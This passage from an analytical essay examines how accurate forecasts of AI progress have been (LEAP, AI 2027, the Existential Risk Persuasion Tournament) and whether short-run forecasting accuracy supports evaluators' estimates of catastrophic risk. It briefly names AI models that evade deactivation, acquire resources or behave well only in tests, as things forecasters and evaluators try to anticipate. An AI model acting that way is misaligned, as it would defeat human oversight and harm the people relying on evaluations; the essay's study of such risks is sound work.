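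The forecasts for the simple scaffold, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, can be scored only by running newer models in the same scaffold, with its limits of 50 messages and two million tokens. Such a run would take few resources compared with most evaluations, and it would be worth doing because these forecasts hold elicitation constant, so any error would come mainly from misjudging how fast the models improved. Errors in the forecasts for the best agents could also come from misjudging how much effort people would put into elicitation, and nobody can separate the two causes.

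The paper also states its two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified inconsistently. The abstract and results give 54% and 87%, but the list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. Using the second pair would cut the error for the best agents from six points to four. This clerical problem is no reason to suspect hedging, but a scoring scheme would have to prevent it by requiring forecasters to register one number for each forecast.

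Some forecasters outside the AI laboratories already grade their own work. AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet with the outcome of every quantitative prediction for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. One prediction was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten qualitative forecasts that its author had made that January. The forecasts still had five months to run. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a run of new theorems, the author at first thought this forecast had clearly failed, but then checked and found the outcome more ambiguous.

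## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Many people outside the AI companies have also forecast AI capabilities, and most underestimated them. The errors were largest in mathematics and programming. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, and some well-known predictions of very rapid change failed.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government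 tournament on geopolitics.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by the panel and others, including Todd, with results up to October 2026. The table combines that comparison with figures the institute has published.

| Question | Forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
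| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours. Median superforecaster: 3.5 hours. Public: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
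| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Median expert: 60% by 2040. Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

On FrontierMath, only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Epoch's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 may have raised scores somewhat, since a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong. But AI had already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 on the original version, a year early.

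The programming forecast proved wrong even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming problems, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. A reader of the post pointed out that there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages make it seem, but the experts' forecast for 2026, equivalent to about two problems, was still much too low.

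The METR question shows more clearly how forecasters went wrong. When the survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This increase, in under three weeks, was most of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

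A simple trend could have produced either the panel's answer or a much higher one. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, the two doubling times give these forecasts for December 31, which was 255 days after the survey opened:

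$$1.5 \times 2^{255/210} \approx 3.5 \text{ hours}, \qquad 1.5 \times 2^{255/135} \approx 5.6 \text{ hours}.$$

The experts and superforecasters forecast almost exactly what the older trend implies. Todd's forecast of six hours, which Todd considered on track in October, is close to what the faster trend since 2024 implies. Many of Todd's earlier forecasts were too low, largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. An organiser who uses a trend line as the baseline for evaluators also has to choose between these trends, and could publish one baseline for each.

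Todd also admits he misread low benchmark scores. On an S-shaped curve like the one Pimpale and colleagues fitted, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two points next time will greatly underestimate later scores.

### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about them in August and September 2025. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them about a year later, although nobody has formally validated the result yet.

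That success alone is weak evidence against the median expert. A 60% chance by 2040 is about 6% per year if spread evenly, and events with a 6% chance do happen. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. But Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, so a single lucky success is an unlikely explanation. A resolver would still need clear rules, because validation could take several years and a question that waited for it would stay open until then.

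AI researchers did no better than the panel. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. This was a mistake about how the two abilities relate, so extending FrontierMath's trend line more carefully would not have corrected it.

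These comparisons probably exaggerate how one-sided the errors were. On questions about the highest score reached by a certain date, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong long before that date, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the date arrives. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may well be too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. Organisers should therefore compare forecasters only on questions whose dates have passed, even if some of the answers are known earlier.

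### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. That date has passed, so their forecasts can now be scored. Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and RE-Bench (1.1 against 1.13). They were too low on Cybench and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

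The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

The participants' confidence was also about right. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and across the seven numerical questions these ranges contained it 77% of the time on average. The exception was the question about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave participants an out-of-date starting figure.

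The survey's questions about OpenAI's risk levels most resemble what an evaluator would have to forecast. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the level would rise in cybersecurity, 65% in model autonomy and 30% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers resolved all three as "yes", so the median forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to establish much. The largest error was on the weapons question, where many participants doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training to create such weapons.

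Forecasts about society were less one-sided. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A "no change" baseline would also have been right, so these answers are weak evidence of skill.

Todd found that company leaders, by contrast, were mostly a little too optimistic, and suggests that readers should have assumed that whatever leaders promised within six months would take six to 18. The results look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The site had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it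 would be writing 90% of code that year.

The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. The site checks whether an event happened by the deadline, while Todd considers how late it was, so a prediction that comes true three months late is a miss on the site but nearly correct by Todd's standard. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

Hit rates are hard to interpret without knowing how likely the forecasters thought each prediction was. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With a hit rate of 48%, the forecasts would be well calibrated if the forecasters had given each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they had given each one 90%.

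### The grading of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes companies automating programming and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Its writers grade it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, so a change that takes twelve months instead of the scenario's six has a pace of 50%. AI Futures Project estimated that by the end of 2025, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

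That figure depends on some difficult choices about scoring. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the project's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the project's published graph, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind partly because its starting point had been too high. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project suggested that this had arguably made the grade too harsh.

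*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in August. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Applying the same measure to LEAP supports this view, at least for mathematics, where a scenario that many people thought extreme was much more accurate than the median expert. The experts gave their FrontierMath forecast for 2030 in the summer of 2025, and AI passed it within about 13 months instead of 64, nearly five times the expected pace.

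Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's writers, have changed their forecasts repeatedly. During 2025 they came to expect slower progress. Programming agents then improved faster than they had expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland, using the same model and much of the same evidence, still put the median at January 2030.

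Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised again in November by METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

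Scoring the 4% as a failure would be premature because the outcome is itself an estimate with a wide margin. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Surpassing experts in every field may also depend on things that faster AI research doesn't provide, such as data from outside computing. An evaluator could make the same mistake by treating a correct forecast about one step as support for a forecast about the next.

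### A lean towards fast progress

When most forecasts are too low, a forecaster can climb the rankings by giving higher numbers on every question. On LiveCodeBench Pro, someone who knew nothing about AI could have beaten both the experts and Todd by doubling the median expert's forecast from 14% to 28%. Because the outcomes of such questions are correlated, a score on forty of them mostly reflects a single opinion.

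Organisers can estimate how much a lean matters by splitting a forecaster's mean squared error into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{mean error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}.$$

Mean squared error has two parts, one from forecasting too high or too low in general and one from misjudging particular questions relative to the others. On the AI Digest survey's four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. The mean squared error is 152, and the first part accounts for 43 of that, or 28%. For Todd's two benchmark forecasts on LEAP, which missed by 62 points and at least 30, the first part accounts for about 89%. These samples are tiny, but an organiser could publish the same split for every evaluator. An evaluator with deep access to a model should have an advantage mainly in the second part, from knowing which abilities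 will improve more than others.

Expecting fast progress did not make forecasts more accurate in 2025. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored slightly worse, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.39). Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for an eight-hour time horizon at 50% reliability by August 2025, but AI did not reach it by then. Some forecasters were therefore cautious in early 2026, and progress turned out to be faster than they expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such change of view, from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be a good deal faster. A ranking of forecasters based only on 2025 would have favoured different people from one based only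 on 2026.

Superforecasters' skill at forecasting geopolitics gave them no clear advantage in forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI progress more than other participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. In LEAP's first surveys, which came later, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but tended to expect less progress where they differed.

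The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. Nine months after the first survey, LEAP asked again how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. The superforecasters' average answer had risen by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour METR horizon at 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the median expert and nine years before the public. It is too early to tell whether the superforecasters' revision made their forecasts more accurate. For now, an organiser choosing outside forecasters to compare with evaluators would do better to pick them by their scores on earlier AI questions than by their record on elections and wars.

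## Whether short-run accuracy goes with better judgement of long-run risk

A good record on AI questions is a reason to trust an evaluator's next forecast about AI. The scheme also rests on the claim that such a record makes the evaluator's estimates of catastrophic risk more credible. This second claim is hard to test because, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) puts it, existential risk has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Later that year, Karger and Tetlock helped to run a tournament that asked the same people both short-run and long-run questions, so researchers could look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts.

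### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 172 questions ranged from AI benchmark scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Each participant estimated the main risks and also had to answer a random selection of the shorter-run questions.

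Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

Nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers needed other incentives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, rewards for predicting what other participants would forecast, and bonuses for persuasive arguments.

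Four months of this changed few minds. The final medians for 2100 were still far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |

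Some of the gap may come from who took part. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

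*The Returns to Science* uses these estimates in its policy analysis and treats them as the "gold standard" for the risk of a biological catastrophe, partly because so many of the participants had a track record in forecasting. That is a good reason only if such a track record is evidence of good judgement about risks of this kind.

### Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

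| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and here the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

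Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in accuracy.

Individual participants did not beat "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat the extrapolation.

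The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### What a correlation near zero can hide

The institute had to correlate short-run accuracy with the size of each person's risk estimate, because nobody can observe how accurate that estimate is. Skilled forecasters could therefore judge the risk better without the correlation showing it. Suppose the true chance of extinction from AI were 1%, skilled forecasters gave answers between 0.5% and 2%, and unskilled ones gave answers between 0.02% and 50%. On a logarithmic scale both groups could have the same average, so skill would be uncorrelated with the size of the estimate even though the skilled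 forecasters were much closer to the truth.

A strong correlation would have been just as hard to interpret. Forecasters who expect little to change will score well in quiet periods and will also give low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, whether or not those estimates are right.

Researchers could still check whether the most accurate participants agree with each other more closely than the others do. Closer agreement would be mild evidence that skill helps, though people with similar training can also share a mistake. Participants disagree a lot overall. In *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of 163 participants' answers about AI, one in twenty of the nonzero answers implied a chance of extinction by 2100 below about one in a million.

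Noise in the scores is another problem, because it makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If accuracy scores have reliability $R_1$ and risk estimates have reliability $R_2$, then on average

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as $0.4\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.2.

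A reliability of 0.3 is a guess, but a reasonable one for a record this short. Even with well over 100 questions per forecaster, the earlier and later scores in Bo and colleagues' study had a correlation of only about 0.6. Suppose that a record of 100 questions has a reliability of 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how shortening a test affects it, gives

$$\frac{0.38\times0.6}{1-0.62\times0.6}\approx 0.36$$

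for 38 questions, and 0.23 for 20. Many participants will have answered fewer than 38, since they had to take only a random selection.

The number of participants also limits what the tournament can show. With about 160 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08. A true correlation of 0.4, appearing as 0.2, would reach statistical significance about 70% of the time. A true correlation of 0.2, appearing as 0.1, would do so less than a quarter of the time. Under these assumptions, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between about -0.3 and 0.3. The tournament is therefore good evidence against a strong link but does little to rule out a modest one.

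The risk estimates may also be less reliable than 0.8. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. One of its employees thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The wording adds noise if it affects some people much more than others, though an effect of the same size on everyone would leave their ranking unchanged.

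Mixing topics could also hide a link between accuracy and risk estimates. A participant who expects new technologies to arrive quickly would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on those about hydrogen and carbon capture. If such people also worry more about AI, accuracy on the AI questions would go with higher risk estimates, but the climate questions would cancel some or all of the effect in an overall score. The group results fit this explanation, since the experts gave the AI outcomes higher probabilities and also estimated a higher risk from AI.

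A correlation based only on AI questions would be worth publishing, but it would rest on few outcomes that largely share a cause. It might show only that people who expect fast progress in AI are also more afraid of it.

### Are track records simply uninformative here?

The result may mean that we can't use short-run questions to judge whose view of long-run risk is better, however many of them resolve. Karger expected something like this before the scores were in. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. If the two groups make the same forecasts about 2024, they will get the same scores whatever happens that year.

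Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly convinced of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views, and felt freer to do so when embarrassing feedback was further off. That may be right, but the pattern also fits people who sincerely agree about the next few years and disagree about what very capable AI will do afterwards. The suggested explanation could also apply to sceptics, who are equally safe from feedback about 2100.

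In a follow-up project, the institute looked harder for informative short-run questions. It brought together 22 people, some who put the risk from AI at about 25% and others at about 0.1%, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Based on these estimates, the best single question could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

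One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Its answer would change the worried group's risk estimate more than the answer to any other question. The sceptics gave a "yes" a 1% chance, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A single evaluation can therefore greatly change the estimate of someone who doesn't expect its result, even though the expected change is small.

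Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of an AI disaster within the next thousand years on the scale of extinction or the loss of half the population. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous and how people would respond.

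Part of the problem is how the questions are written. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, concludes that some of the tournament's questions failed as early warnings because people who disagreed about long-run risk expected the same short-run results. Organisers can check for this before any questions resolve by comparing the forecasts of evaluators with high and low risk estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) test a way to find better questions, in which experts draw up networks of short-run events and estimate how informative each would be.

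### Or do the AI misses count against low estimates?

The other reading is that the overall score obscures the relevant evidence. A forecaster who was surprised by AI on all four outcomes in the table has shown a faulty understanding of AI progress, and a low estimate of AI risk might depend on that understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who recalled that many of the others suspected that recent progress was hype like that of earlier decades. Anyone who gave a low estimate for that reason should now raise it.

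How much the benchmark results should change a low estimate of AI risk depends on how much of that estimate came from doubts about progress. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI more than doubled, from 0.38% to 1%, but was still only a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap must come from other beliefs, such as how well people will control the technology, and the benchmark results don't test those.

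As a rough calculation, suppose an outside observer starts by trusting the two groups' views of AI equally. The experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give the observer odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But faster progress in language models probably largely explains all four, so 3 to 1 is a safer figure.

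We can generously assume that whichever group understands AI progress better is also right about extinction. An observer who starts at 1.7%, midway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, would then move to 2.3% with a ratio of 3 to 1, or to 3.0% with 65 to 1. An observer who had relied entirely on the superforecasters would have more reason to move, but the misses don't justify an estimate above the experts' for either observer.

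The misses seem to weaken one common argument for low estimates, that AI will advance slowly, and to have little bearing on the others. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts. The superforecasters on its later expert panel have since come to expect a larger impact from AI.

Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy doesn't produce agreement either. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, and notes that the group expects more transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. In the summer of 2022, the Metaculus community gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9%. An organiser can therefore get very different answers by choosing a different set of good forecasters. The gap doesn't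 show that good forecasters are really more pessimistic, because Metaculus may attract people who were already worried.

### How far skill carries across topics and years

Forecasting skill lasts from one year to the next when the questions stay similar. The best evidence comes from the US government tournament of 2011 to 2015, in which the Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters. Aldous quotes the project's finding that they stayed accurate for two years running "across hundreds of questions and a wide array of topics". Researchers in this area estimate that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25 to 40%, and that training people improves it by 8 to 12%.

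The topics varied, but nearly all were geopolitical or economic, and the questions resolved soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well, but calls extending this to long-range questions an open problem. Sempere suggests that skill might not carry over because forecasters may apply rules learned from experience without noticing. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades.

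Hardly anyone has collected numerical forecasts and then waited decades to score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that Tetlock collected from a few dozen people in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. He asked them which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

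Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than other well-educated forecasters did, with a mean Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Their score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years. About 12% of the countries in question became declared nuclear powers over 25 years. A forecaster who knew that frequency in advance and gave it as the probability for every country would have scored about 0.105, so the specialists had foresight about which countries to worry about.

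Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance, and errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as they did for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while border changes don't follow principles that are as reliable.

The study is small, with only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and just three countries changed status. Participants had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The result is encouraging for such subjects, but expecting the same for AI would be rash, because the pace of change there has repeatedly surprised forecasters.

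In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which makes the study the closest precedent for scoring people on ordinary questions and then consulting them about a catastrophe:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

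The specialists had the better record on proliferation, but this doesn't help an observer choose between the two groups on nuclear war, because their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same. The specialists' Brier score on nuclear war over the first 25 years was better, 0.01 against 0.06, but only because they had given lower probabilities to something that didn't happen. If a war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

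The long-range answers can still be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If the risk stays constant, an 11% chance over 25 years implies about 37% over 100 years, close to the specialists' 40%. The others' 18% implies about 55%, well above the 42% they gave. Averages can mislead because individuals within a group differ, but Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' proliferation forecasts came closest to compounding risk correctly. An organiser could test evaluators this way by asking for the chance of an AI catastrophe over one, five and 20 years. Evaluators who gave inconsistent answers would need to explain them, for example by saying that they expect the risk to rise or fall. Consistent answers could still all be wrong.

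The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will provide more evidence when its next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to compare accuracy on the 2024, 2030 and eventually 2050 questions, which will show whether the people who were right about two years ahead are also right about eight or 28. The comparison can only cover events that leave survivors to score the forecasts.

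## Which parts of a catastrophe estimate a track record can inform

To estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, an evaluator has to judge several things, and scored forecasts bear on only some of them. One way to separate them is to write the estimate as a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}) \times P(\text{great harm})$$

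An attempt may come from a person using the model or from the model itself. Each probability after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened. In the invented example below, the four probabilities multiply to 0.1% per year.

| Factor | Example | Questions that resolve within months | What those questions miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% | What will further elicitation or the next model show? | Whether passing the tests means being able to do the harm |
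| Attempt | 10% | How many attempts at misuse will the developer detect? | Rare, careful attackers, and models that behave well only in tests |
| Safeguards fail | 20% | Will outsiders jailbreak the model within 60 days? | Attackers who keep their methods secret |
| Great harm | 10% | Hardly any | How far the damage would spread and how well the authorities would respond |

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that to say confidently whether a model increases biological risk, we need both a sound account of how the harm would occur and a robust way to test that account. A capability forecast tests one step in that account.

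Suppose the evaluator could be wrong by a factor of 2 about capability, in either direction, and by a factor of 3 about each of the other three. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up, and the whole estimate is uncertain by a factor of

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + 3(\ln 3)^2} \approx 7.6.$$

The 0.1% could then be from about 0.013% to 0.76%. Perfect capability forecasts would remove the first term but reduce the factor only to 6.7, giving a range from 0.015% to 0.67%. The reduction is small because the logarithms are squared, so the largest uncertainties contribute most of the total.

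The gain is much larger when capability is the main unknown. Criminals constantly attack company networks, and there are records of how often they get in and what the break-ins cost. An evaluator asked whether a model can automate such attacks might be uncertain by a factor of 10 about the capability and by only 1.5 about each of the other factors. The whole estimate would then be uncertain by a factor of 11, and perfect capability forecasts would cut that to 2.

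Capability forecasts also help when they put the probability close to zero. If an evaluator with a well-calibrated record puts the chance that the model has the capability at 5% instead of 50%, the estimate in the table falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, however uncertain the other factors are. Learning that the model definitely has the capability would only double the estimate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. An evaluator's record is most valuable while a model still seems to be below the threshold. Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, most of the remaining uncertainty about harm was in the other three factors.

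### From a capability to an epidemic

A capability forecast would be easier to use if experts had already estimated how much the capability raises the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025). The participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026.

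The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

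Anyone who held both median views must have put the chance of the capability arriving by early 2026 at 20% or less, because a higher chance multiplied by 1.5% would exceed 0.3%. When the capability arrived, that person should have raised their risk estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

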